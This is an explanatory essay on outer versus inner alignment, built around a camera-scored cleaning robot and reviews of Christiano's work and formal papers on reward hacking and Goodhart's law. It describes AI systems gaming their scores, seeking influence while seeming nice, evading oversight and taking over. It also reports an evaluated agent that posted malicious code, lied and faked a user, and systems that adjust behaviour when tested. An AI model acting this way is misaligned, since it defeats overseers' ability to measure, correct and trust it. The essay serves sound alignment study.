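# Optimising a system for X and getting one that pursues Y: two alignment problems and why they are confused

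## What are the two problems?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their builders want. This is difficult partly because engineers train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. They choose an objective, a score for how well the system has done, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until the score is high.

Designers who train a system this way on an objective X can be unhappy with the result for two reasons. The system may do very well on X, but X turns out not to be what they wanted. Or training may produce a system that plans towards another goal, Y, which was merely correlated with X during training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, treats these as separate concerns.

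### Training as a search

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a different policy, which is a rule for turning what the system observes into actions. Training searches among these policies. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, its actions receive a score on X, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. After many repetitions, the final policy is whichever one scored well in the situations that came up. Those situations and their frequencies make up the training distribution.

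The search optimises X, but the policy it finds may not aim at X, or at anything. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which a human designer optimised to keep water in but which optimises nothing itself. Natural selection optimised people for reproduction, and people do pursue goals, but mostly other ones. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay by one of that paper's co-authors, observes that gamete donation would be far more popular if people cared about replication directly.

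The same essay explains where the slack comes from. In standard reinforcement learning the reward adjusts the policy between actions. When the policy picks an action, it has no reward in front of it to consult, so if it steers by anything, it steers by something that training left inside it. That something may be a faithful copy of X. It may also be a stand-in. Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as two nested searches, which in the letters used here come out as:

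$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[X(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[Y_\theta(\pi)]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, π for a policy, and 𝔼 for an average over situations. The left-hand line describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy scores best on X. The right-hand line describes a policy that pursues its goal Y, with the simplifying assumption that it does so perfectly. Y does not appear in the left-hand line. Training scores the policy's behaviour, so any Y that produces the same behaviour on the training distribution gets the same score.

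A policy that works as the right-hand line describes is a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions by predicting which will bring about its goal. (This use of the word is unrelated to the ethical theory.) Many policies don't work this way. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what training selects for, gives the example of a circuit that grabs trash whenever trash appears near the centre of the visual field. Rewards can strengthen that circuit without the policy predicting any consequences, and a policy made only of such reflexes has no Y.

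It is hard to establish whether a given network has an objective of its own. For Hubinger and colleagues, this depends on the network's internal structure, specifically whether it searches through options and evaluates them against an objective it represents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, we can still use "the policy plans towards Y" in a more modest sense, as a prediction that the policy will find new routes to Y in places it has never seen, where a reflex would fail.

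### A cleaning robot

Suppose some designers train a robot to clean rooms, and a camera on the wall does the scoring.

| | Meaning | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| V | the outcome the designers care about, whether or not they can write it down | a clean room |
| X | the score by which training selects among policies | the camera sees no dust |
| Y | whatever the trained policy plans towards, if it plans towards anything | the amount of dust swept up |

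Both halves of the example are adapted from earlier work. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined an office robot that earns reward when it finds no messes, so it switches off its own vision or covers the mess with something it cannot see through. The sweeping robot comes from Hubinger and colleagues. Their robot aims to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible, so when it gets the chance, it tips the dust back out to sweep it again. The example here weighs the dust instead of counting the sweeps only to make the arithmetic easier.

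The camera reading and the dust total are both proxies, quantities that correlate with another quantity in familiar conditions but can stop doing so elsewhere. The designers chose the camera reading as a proxy, while nobody chose the dust total.

The numbers in this example are invented. A shift lasts ten hours, each room starts with 100 grams of dust, and sweeping it all up takes an hour. V is the number of hours the floor is actually clean, X is the number of hours the camera detects no dust, and Y is the number of grams swept up. In the training rooms, the camera is out of reach and the dust drops into a sealed bin, so cleaning is the only option. In the deployment room, the camera is within reach, there is a cloth that can cover it, and the bin opens. Of the three policies compared, the first always cleans. The second covers the camera where it can and otherwise cleans. The third scatters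 dust and sweeps it up again where it can, and otherwise cleans.

| Policy | Training: V | Training: X | Training: Y | Deployment: V | Deployment: X | Deployment: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans | 9 | 9 | 100 | 9 | 9 | 100 |
| Covers the camera | 9 | 9 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Scatters and re-sweeps | 9 | 9 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

In training, the rows are identical, and nobody could tell these policies apart by any score on X or by watching the robot work. In deployment, each policy ranks first in a different column.

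The robot that covers the camera shows the first problem. It optimises X, but the result is bad because X differs from V. It gets the best possible score on the designers' measure while the floor stays dirty all day. The robot that scatters dust shows the second problem. Training on X has produced a consequentialist that pursues a goal other than X, and it scores zero on the designers' measure.

The two problems respond differently to more varied training, which makes one failure more likely and the other less likely. If the training rooms contain a cloth and a reachable camera, the search will tend to favour covering the camera, which scores ten points instead of nine. If the rooms contain bins that open, scattering loses points, so the search will tend to move away from it.

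*Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay that compares several ways of distinguishing the two problems, begins with a test, which is roughly to put a trained policy in a new environment without retraining it and score its behaviour by the original X. If the behaviour is competent but unwanted, a high score indicates a failure of the first kind and a low score indicates a failure of the second. Incompetent behaviour is neither. *Utility ≠ Reward* illustrates the difference between incompetence and the second kind of failure with an agent trained in mazes whose exit doors are always red, then moved to mazes with blue doors and red objects. If the agent walks into walls, as it might, it is simply incompetent in the new mazes. If it navigates well but heads for the red objects, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is a failure of the second kind.

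The test requires someone to apply X in the new environment, which the essay concedes is a weakness. Applying X is easy enough when the robot moves from one office to another. In a sawmill, though, people can reasonably disagree about whether sawdust counts as dust, and so about which kind of failure has occurred.

The behaviour alone doesn't show which problem a system has, either. *Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, describes a robot that makes messes in order to clean them up, like the one in the last row of the table. In the textbook's example, though, the fault lies in X, because the designers reward the robot for cleaning messes and making more of them is the best way to score.

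### The names for the two tasks

The usual terms come from Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment is the task of making X match V, and inner alignment is that of making Y match X. They call X the base objective and Y the mesa-objective. A policy that has a Y is called a mesa-optimizer. Some researchers think the outer/inner distinction is misleading, but it is widely used in the literature.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the two problems goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. As an example of misspecification, it describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. For misgeneralisation, it cites an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept heading for the original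 spot.

Misgeneralisation is the broader term, since it can cover a policy that acts as if it had a goal but has none internally. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* calls the broader property "objective robustness" and reserves "inner alignment" for policies that internally optimise for something.

The phrase "the alignment problem" also needs care, because papers focus on different gaps. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines it as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning, which is the gap between V and X and leaves out Y. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) instead assumes a perfectly specified reward and asks how to make sure the model pursues the intended objective rather than a correlated proxy it picked up in training.

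### Four combinations

To see whether the two matches depend on each other, suppose the designers replace the camera with an inspector who checks the floor by hand every hour and never makes a mistake. X now equals V. The cases below combine the two possible scorers with several possible goals.

| | Y matches X | Y does not match X |
|---|---|---|
| **X matches V** (inspector) | The robot plans for a clean floor and cleans. Neither problem. | The robot plans for dust swept up and scatters it. Second problem alone. |
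| **X does not match V** (camera) | The robot plans for a dust-free camera reading and covers the lens. First problem alone. | The robot plans for dust swept up and scatters it: both problems. Or it plans for a clean floor and cleans: the mismatches cancel. |

Every cell is possible, so the problems are logically independent. People tend to doubt the top right cell, but a perfect score can still produce a badly behaved robot. The training columns show that the inspector and the camera award the same nine points to the same conduct in those rooms. Swapping one for the other therefore gives the search no new information, and it can end on the same dust-scattering policy as before. Google DeepMind (2022) made the general point with two imagined advanced systems, one that does what its designers intend and one that has an undesired goal but knows that misbehaviour will bring a penalty. They behave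 alike throughout training, so either could emerge even when the specification rewards only intended behaviour.

The bottom left cell shows the converse, a robot that covers the lens because it is perfectly inner aligned. The first problem can also occur without a planner, since a reflex that drapes a cloth over any camera in reach would earn the same ten points.

When both mismatches are present, they may not interact. The robot that scatters dust under a camera would do the same under an inspector, so replacing the camera would not help. The mismatches can also reinforce each other. Imagine a policy that covers the camera with a cloth, then scatters and sweeps dust for the rest of the shift. Ignoring the time it takes to hang the cloth, it scores 10 on X, 1,000 on Y and 0 on V. Further training in the deployment room would have penalised scattering dust in view of the camera, but it would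 not penalise this policy, because 10 is the highest possible score on X.

The two problems can also cancel out. A robot trained on the camera's score, X, might come to plan for a clean floor, which is not quite what the camera measured. In deployment it scores nine on X where ten was available, but the designers get exactly what they wanted, and changing its goal to match X would make it worse. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* allows for this, saying that outer and inner alignment together are enough to give a system the right aims, "though not necessarily vice versa". *Outer vs inner misalignment* excludes this case by definition, counting a low-scoring policy as misaligned only if its behaviour is also undesirable. *Utility ≠ Reward* suggests that designers might aim for such a result on purpose, aligning the policy directly to people and using the reward only as a means of doing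 so.

Something close to this cancellation probably happens already. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, many current models likely finish reinforcement learning without adopting tricks that their reward would have favoured, because they never came across them in training. This is less reassuring than the case of the robot with the clean-floor goal, because a model that never found the cloth has not learned to care about the floor, and a longer or more inventive search might still find the cloth.

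## Where does Christiano draw the distinction?

Christiano stated the distinction most briefly in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They were discussing capability amplification, Christiano's proposal for building a strong AI system out of weak ones. Designers start with a weak system they trust, have many copies of it work on a problem together, train a new system to imitate the group, and repeat with the new system. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) sets out Yudkowsky's doubts, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs.

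### X and only X

One of those doubts begins with ordinary reinforcement learning. Designers can often check that a system's output does X. But they want an output optimised for X and nothing else, which is much harder to check. Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem.

His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The designers can run it on many scrambled cubes and train on a loss, a score that training tries to make as low as possible. A simple loss for a program *p* would be:

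$$L(p) = \text{share of cubes left unsolved} + \lambda \times \text{average number of turns}$$

Here λ sets the penalty for each turn. Suppose two programs make exactly the same turns, but one also manipulates the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile-phone signals. Both get the same loss. Adding a penalty for phone signals would deal with that behaviour, but nobody can list all the other unwanted behaviours, and some would be very hard to detect in the output. So a careful team has to solve new problems before training, while a careless team can train on the loss straight away. Yudkowsky thought this and similar difficulties could easily add two years to a careful project.

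The loss allows the program to send signals but doesn't reward it for them, so the loss doesn't explain why the program would send them. The robot, by contrast, earned an extra point for covering its camera. The two cases are easy to confuse because the loss here also leaves out something the designers care about, which makes this look like the first problem.

Christiano wrote in his reply that reinforcement learning optimises the agent only for X, but that "optimization for X is liable to produce a Y-optimizer". Training then optimises the agent's actions for X, while the agent optimises them for Y. This is the second alignment problem. Christiano's claim is narrower than Yudkowsky's, in which Y could be any hidden property of the output, including an accidental one. A system that aims at Y will look for new ways to bring it about, whereas an accidental side effect does harm only by bad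 luck.

One commenter suggested fixing the problem by improving X. Designers would train a model to predict how much people value any event, then use its predictions as the reward, so that unwanted signals would lower the score. This would discourage any Y that showed up in the system's behaviour during training, but it would not help with a system pursuing Y that had no occasion to misbehave until later, like the dust-scattering robot under the perfect inspector.

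Yudkowsky's own hope was imitation. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no hidden extras. But he thought exact copying would take a superintelligence, and a copy that was merely good enough to fool a human judge would carry no guarantee about any Y the judge couldn't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He proposed two steps instead:

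1. A smarter overseer examines the agent's actions with some access to its reasoning, for instance because the two share parameters. The overseer can then tell when the agent has chosen an action for a bad consequence Y. Christiano calls this informed oversight.
2. The designers look for situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly. Alternatively, they prove that it won't, or understand its internals well enough to see why it won't.

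The first step improves the score, since an overseer who notices the phone signals can penalise them. The second deals with situations that the score never covered. The steps don't correspond exactly to the two problems, because the overseer is partly looking for signs of a Y-optimiser. Christiano thought he needed both steps, and wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either one was impossible.

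They also disagreed about how hard the second problem is. A commenter quoted Yudkowsky's example of natural selection, which didn't make reproduction people's goal. Christiano replied that this shows the problem exists but is little evidence of how hard it is, because evolution involved no attempt to prevent it. Designers can train a system in situations where pursuing X would lead to different behaviour than pursuing other possible goals, or where the system appears to be unmonitored. He also thought they could aim for something easier than a precise goal, much as it's easier to breed an animal to be docile than to care about one complicated thing.

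### Getting what you measure, and seeking influence

A year later, in *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described what he expected to happen if nobody solved "intent alignment", his term for getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Readers often match the essay's two parts with the two problems.

Part I is about goals that are easy to measure. If Christiano wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, he can try many approaches and see which ones work. If he wants to help Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants, trial and error helps much less, because he can't quickly measure whether he has succeeded. It's also easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and to raise people's reported satisfaction than to improve their lives. Institutions already favour what they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the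 gap between how well we pursue measurable goals and how well we pursue others, because it can search through far more strategies.

In Christiano's scenario, companies eventually make their profits mostly through manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces create a false sense of security and suppress complaints. For a while people notice these failures and fix the measures. Then fixing the measures also becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so people leave it to trial and error, which again needs a measurable target. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a while.

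This is the first problem on a large scale, with many different Xs and no single designer. It can occur even when no one is careless. A police chief may know that reported crime is a poor measure and still use it because there is no better one.

Part II concerns policies that seek influence for their own purposes. Once training searches among policies that understand the world, some of them may be of this kind, and they will also score well, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence.

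Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find such policies. It might find them often, because many goals would lead a policy to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training gradually modifies policies that already do well, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to improve performance. Even then, if that policy's idea of its goal is imperfect, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a better idea of the goal would. He concludes that influence-seeking is very plausible "by default". He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if designers worked hard to prevent it.

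Influence-seeking policies would be difficult to remove. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for gaining power. Anyone trying to suppress the influence-seekers has to understand more than the influence-seekers do, and may need help from other AI systems, which training could also make influence-seeking. The influence-seekers have reason to behave usefully as long as people could recover from a revolt. Christiano imagines that a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might end that period, with failures in some automated systems causing failures in others.

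Part II covers only those cases of the second problem in which a policy serves X as a means to its own goal. Christiano elsewhere calls such a policy a downstream daemon. The dust-scattering robot isn't one, because it doesn't seek influence or understand that anyone is scoring it. Pursuing its goal just happened to score well in the training rooms. Part II is also broader than the second problem in one respect, since the influence-seeker could be a whole bureaucracy or an automated company, and the trial and error could be engineers adjusting a system by hand.

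Christiano also writes that "there isn't a clean line" between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. One of his examples is an automated corporation that takes the money and runs. Suppose its owners trained it to maximise its recorded profit. If the theft counts as profit, the corporation may still be maximising it. If it earned profits only to pay for some other plan, it had a different goal all along. Telling these cases apart requires deciding what "recorded profit" means for a company that has fled with its accounts.

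Christiano describes Part I as "going out with a whimper" and Part II as "going out with a bang". A commenter objected that this kind of phrasing misleads readers into imagining futures without robot armies. The commenter pointed out that systems pursuing bad proxies could also end up controlling military force and use it against people who try to correct them. The amount of violence in a catastrophe therefore doesn't show which problem caused it.

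### The first problem on its own

Christiano made the same point in fiction two years later. "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (2021) describes a world in which inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem. Machine learning systems run factories, investment and defence, and people supervise them through sensors, audits and reports. When the systems do something that looks good but isn't, people improve the measurements. This works until the systems become able to defeat all of this supervision. They compromise or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who would intervene, so that the world looks perfect by every measure used in training.

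This story is the camera and cloth example on the scale of a civilisation. Christiano did not present it as his central forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expects, society copes better than he expects, and the outcome is worse. The story is therefore weak evidence about what will happen, but it shows how the first problem could cause a catastrophe without much contribution from the second, since making each system pursue its training objective more faithfully would not have saved anyone.

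In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, Christiano gave two reasons why it could be hard to take work back from AI. There may be no comparably efficient way to get the work done, and people may be unsure how things are going. In the story, that uncertainty results directly from the first alignment problem, because the systems have learned to satisfy the same reports people would consult.

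Christiano claimed more generally in 2022 that there is probably no physically implemented reward function that an arbitrarily smart AI could safely optimise as hard as possible. A reward has to come from something in the world, such as a camera, a program or a person giving ratings, and a capable enough system may find a way to deceive or control that source. If he is right, nobody could build the infallible inspector from the cleaning example, though it is still a useful thought experiment. A real inspector's scores would match V only until the robot could fool or coerce the inspector. The claim leaves open how capable a system would have to be before this happened, but it implies that designers can't solve alignment just by choosing a fixed reward and making the system care about it, because a sufficiently capable system that cared about that reward would be dangerous.

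### The warnings of 2026

By September 2026, Christiano saw a meaningful risk that rapidly accelerating AI capabilities would lead to irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano, 2026). A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Sizov, 2026), includes his explanation. Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as possible. He wrote that this could, in theory, lead the agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks in pursuit of misaligned goals related to reward, and that recent incidents suggest the risk is more than theoretical.

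The policies in Part II sought influence for their own purposes and scored well as a means of getting it, whereas here the goals are tied to the reward itself. An agent that seized power to secure its reward would look like the influence-seekers of Part II, but its goal would be close to X. That makes it harder to classify than the failures in either part of the 2019 essay.

Christiano then gave the Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, over three evenings in Toronto from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened the first lecture by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. By a takeover, he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in control,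 and that people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. This definition doesn't specify whether those goals come from X or from somewhere else, so either problem could lead to a takeover.

His warning about grading is more specific. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the lecturers' argument that training on human ratings gives AI systems an incentive to score highly, which is different from teaching them to help people, and that the systems are learning to game the grading. This is the first problem, where the rating is X, real help is V, and the systems have found ways to raise the rating without helping more.

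Christiano's main example is less clear-cut. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to complete a challenge. When the human maintaining the software obstructed it, the agent lied and created a fake user to vouch for the code. If the challenge awarded full marks for success by any method, the agent optimised the score it was given, and that score was badly chosen. But the behaviour doesn't show whether the agent was aiming for a score, for completing the challenge, or for some other goal it had acquired in training.

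Testing may not settle the matter either. Christiano said in the third lecture that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Both a system that wants good grades and one that is hiding another goal would do this.

Christiano discussed better graders in an interview published a few days later. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his view that better graders, along with fixes for the tricks models use to score highly, will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. This is consistent with his 2022 claim about reward functions, since a better grader is still something in the world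 that a smarter system might learn to fool.

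## Why might we be unhappy if X really were optimised?

If Christiano is right that no physical reward function is safe to optimise without limit, then the problem can lie in X alone. We can study this problem separately from Y by supposing that something, such as a training algorithm, a trained policy or a government department, pushes X as high as it will go.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described a difficulty with using statistics to steer monetary policy. It became known as Goodhart's law, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give in its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One of their examples is exams, where the marks are X and what students know is V. The law works in steps:

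1. Students who know more usually get higher marks, so X and V go together.
2. Mild pressure to get good marks makes students study, and both X and V rise.
3. After a while, more study adds few marks, but cheating would still add many.
4. Strong pressure leads students to cheat. Marks keep rising while knowledge falls.

The correlation in step 1 was real, but it held only for the things students ordinarily did. A high mark can come from knowledge or from something else. If something else can produce higher marks than knowledge can, a wide enough search for high marks will find it.

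Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids, cliff edges and branching trees. In each world, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality. They optimised each proxy under increasing pressure, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. But the proxies were random blends, so this percentage is weak evidence of how often rewards that people design will fail.

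The researchers also explain the fall geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction, and a policy scores well if it lies far along that direction. If the directions of X and V are less than a right angle apart, moving straight towards higher X also raises V. But eventually the optimiser reaches a face of the solid and can only raise X further by moving along it, which may lower V.

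### When X leaves things out

X often differs from V because it leaves out some of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, V depends on L attributes of the world and rises with each of them. X depends on only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and also rises with each. Raising any attribute uses limited resources, so only states within the resource limit are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

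They prove that if optimising X settles on a final state, every attribute missing from X is at its minimum in that state. If one weren't, lowering it a little would free resources that the optimiser could spend on an attribute X does cover. That would raise X, so the state could not have been final.

That final state may or may not be bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which the loss has no limit:

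- For every level of V, the states that are affordable and at least that good form a compact set. This means that the set includes its edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually either exceed the budget or fall below that level.
- At least one attribute missing from X has a low enough floor.

When both conditions hold, optimising X eventually pushes V below any given level. Diminishing returns tend to make the first condition true, because each further gain in one attribute is worth less relative to the losses it causes in others.

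The philosopher Sven Neth provides a convenient case with two attributes (Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*). People care about happiness, *h*, and beauty, *b*, and V is their sum. The budget is

$$2^h + 2^b \le 20$$

so each extra unit of either attribute costs twice as much as the last. Beauty is hard to measure, so the designers set X = *h*. The world starts with two units of each, and the optimiser leaves beauty alone until it needs the resources. The last two rows use lower floors than Neth's, to show what happens as the floor drops.

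| State | *h* (= X) | *b* | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Budget runs out | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| End, if the floor for *b* is 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| End, if the floor is −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| End, if the floor is −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

At first X and V rise together because there are unused resources. After that, the optimiser can raise happiness only by reducing beauty. Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 raises X by about 0.07 and lowers V by about 100. The optimiser still does this because beauty doesn't count towards X.

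Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but X covers only two of the four. Whichever two they choose, V eventually falls below its starting level.

### Can an imperfect X be completely safe?

The model above depends on attributes competing for resources. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, dropped that assumption and asked whether any imperfect X is safe in a strict sense. Write J for a policy's average score. They call X and V hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

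$$J_X(\pi) < J_X(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_V(\pi) > J_V(\pi')$$

In words, switching from π to π′ improves X but makes V worse. If no such pair exists, X and V are unhackable, meaning that no improvement in X can reduce V.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point on V. If X gives a point only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher on X than cleaning the other two rooms (one point against none) but lower on V (one against two), so the pair is hackable. If X gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on X but lower on V, so the pair is not hackable, even though X leaves out the kitchen.

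But X and V are unhackable only if the robot never acts at random. A robot that cleans just the attic averages 1 on both X and V. One that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten averages 0.9 on X and 1.9 on V. Switching from the second robot to the first raises X but lowers V, which makes them hackable.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. A constant reward is useless for training, so in practice X has to rank every policy in the same order as V.

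The intuition comes from mixing policies. Suppose X and V are unhackable and neither is constant. Then one policy is best on both, and another is worst on both. A robot could toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of the two to follow. Changing the weight gives mixtures at every level between worst and best. Now suppose some other policy scores the same on X as the mixture that follows the best policy 40% of the time, and the same on V as the mixture that does so 60% of the time. The 50% mixture then scores higher than this policy on X but lower on V, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must match the same mixture on both X and V, which means that X and V rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues use a more geometric argument to extend the result to policies that can't remember a coin toss.

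The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on X, or only policies that are almost deterministic. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable X that is neither constant nor equivalent to V.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that harm will follow. A robot that fully optimises the score for the attic and bedroom will clean both rooms, which is a decent result. The definition is also symmetrical, so it counts cases that nobody should worry about. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a way to solve climate change. If it did, the resulting policy would score badly on X and well on V, and the pair would count as hackable.

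### Mistaking a means for an end

Optimising an X that is only slightly wrong can do severe damage in some environments. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows this for errors that confuse reward with value. Here, reward is what people want for its own sake, and the value of a situation is the reward they can expect to follow from it. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant that infers she loves the taste of vegetables has mistaken value for reward.

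Write V(s) for the true reward in a situation *s*, and W(s) for its value. Up to a change of scale, X conflates the two to degree β if

$$X(s) = (1-\beta)\,V(s) + \beta\,W(s)$$

The example has three states. In the common state, which is worth 0, an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches a stepping stone, which is worth −1 per step. It can stay there indefinitely or move to the goal, which is worth a large amount M and immediately sends it back to the common state.

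Take ε = 0.01 and M = 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. Now let the designers' X be 5% value and 95% true reward. Their formulas give these figures, with the value of the common state set to zero:

| Situation | True reward, V(s) | Value, W(s) | X(s) when β = 0.05 |
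|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

The stepping stone has a high value because the goal is one step away. The goal still scores far higher on X than everything else, so X looks almost right. But an agent that keeps moving earns about 1.02 per step on X, while an agent that stays on the stepping stone earns 3.90. Optimising X therefore leaves the agent on the stepping stone forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible in this world. With these numbers, any β above about 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small β is, the same thing happens if M is large enough and ε small enough.

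They trace the failure to two features of the environment. The agent can't return often to the most rewarding situations, and it can return freely to some situation that is promising but unrewarding in itself. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder to reach a key but stayed at the top rung indefinitely.

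Learning X from human choices can easily cause the confusion. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they judge each clip only by the rewards inside it. If people actually prefer clips that end in promising situations, the algorithm counts that promise as reward for the situation itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the clips show single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant, so β is 1.

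Their theorem about small errors covers only the three-situation example, and they expect real errors to fit their definition of conflation only loosely. Designers would also notice an agent stuck on a ladder and fix the reward, although the agent might then get stuck on another stepping stone. Rewarding progress is not always a mistake, because researchers have known since 1999 how to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policies are best.

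### How much must the designers specify?

Fixing an objective one error at a time works only if the errors run out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that they won't for a very capable system. Its example is an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every such trick in advance.

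The argument compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective rearranges the world in ways that are almost certainly bad. Catastrophe, in their definition, means doing worse than a threshold *t* that lies between these two levels. Under their assumptions, any X that avoids it must carry at least this many bits of information about V:

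$$I(V;X) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\,D(t \,\|\, q)$$

Here *q* is roughly how well the maximiser of a random objective does, and *p* is the greatest chance a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome it chose. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how different a coin with bias *t* is from a coin with bias *q*. The factor 1/*p* is there because many good outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so X has to identify plenty of alternatives.

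Whether the total is prohibitive depends on the values chosen. With *t* = 0.5, *q* = 0.01 and *p* equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which designers could easily supply. The paper reaches an impossible total by treating an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will ever observe. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and X might need millions or billions of these records. The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A second version groups equally good outcomes together, but it still assumes that nothing can be learned about one group from another. People's preferences are more regular than that, so the bound may greatly overstate what designers have to specify.

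### Testing the conditions for failure

Neth accepts that optimising proxies is often harmful, but he thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compactness condition is the wrong explanation. In one way the condition is too weak, because the happiness and beauty example satisfies it, yet with a floor of 0, optimising the proxy slightly improves the world, from 4 to 4.25. The theorem only shows that V would collapse if the floor were low enough, and the actual floor might not be that low.

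In another way the condition is too strong, because it can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we squash V into the range between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. Every feasible state is now worth at least 0, and because the condition ignores the floors, the set of these states is unbounded and therefore not compact. Yet the optimiser behaves exactly as before and ends up in the same lopsided state.

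Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state where V is as high as possible, at least one attribute missing from X is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** in the world as it is now, some attribute missing from X is above its floor, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present.

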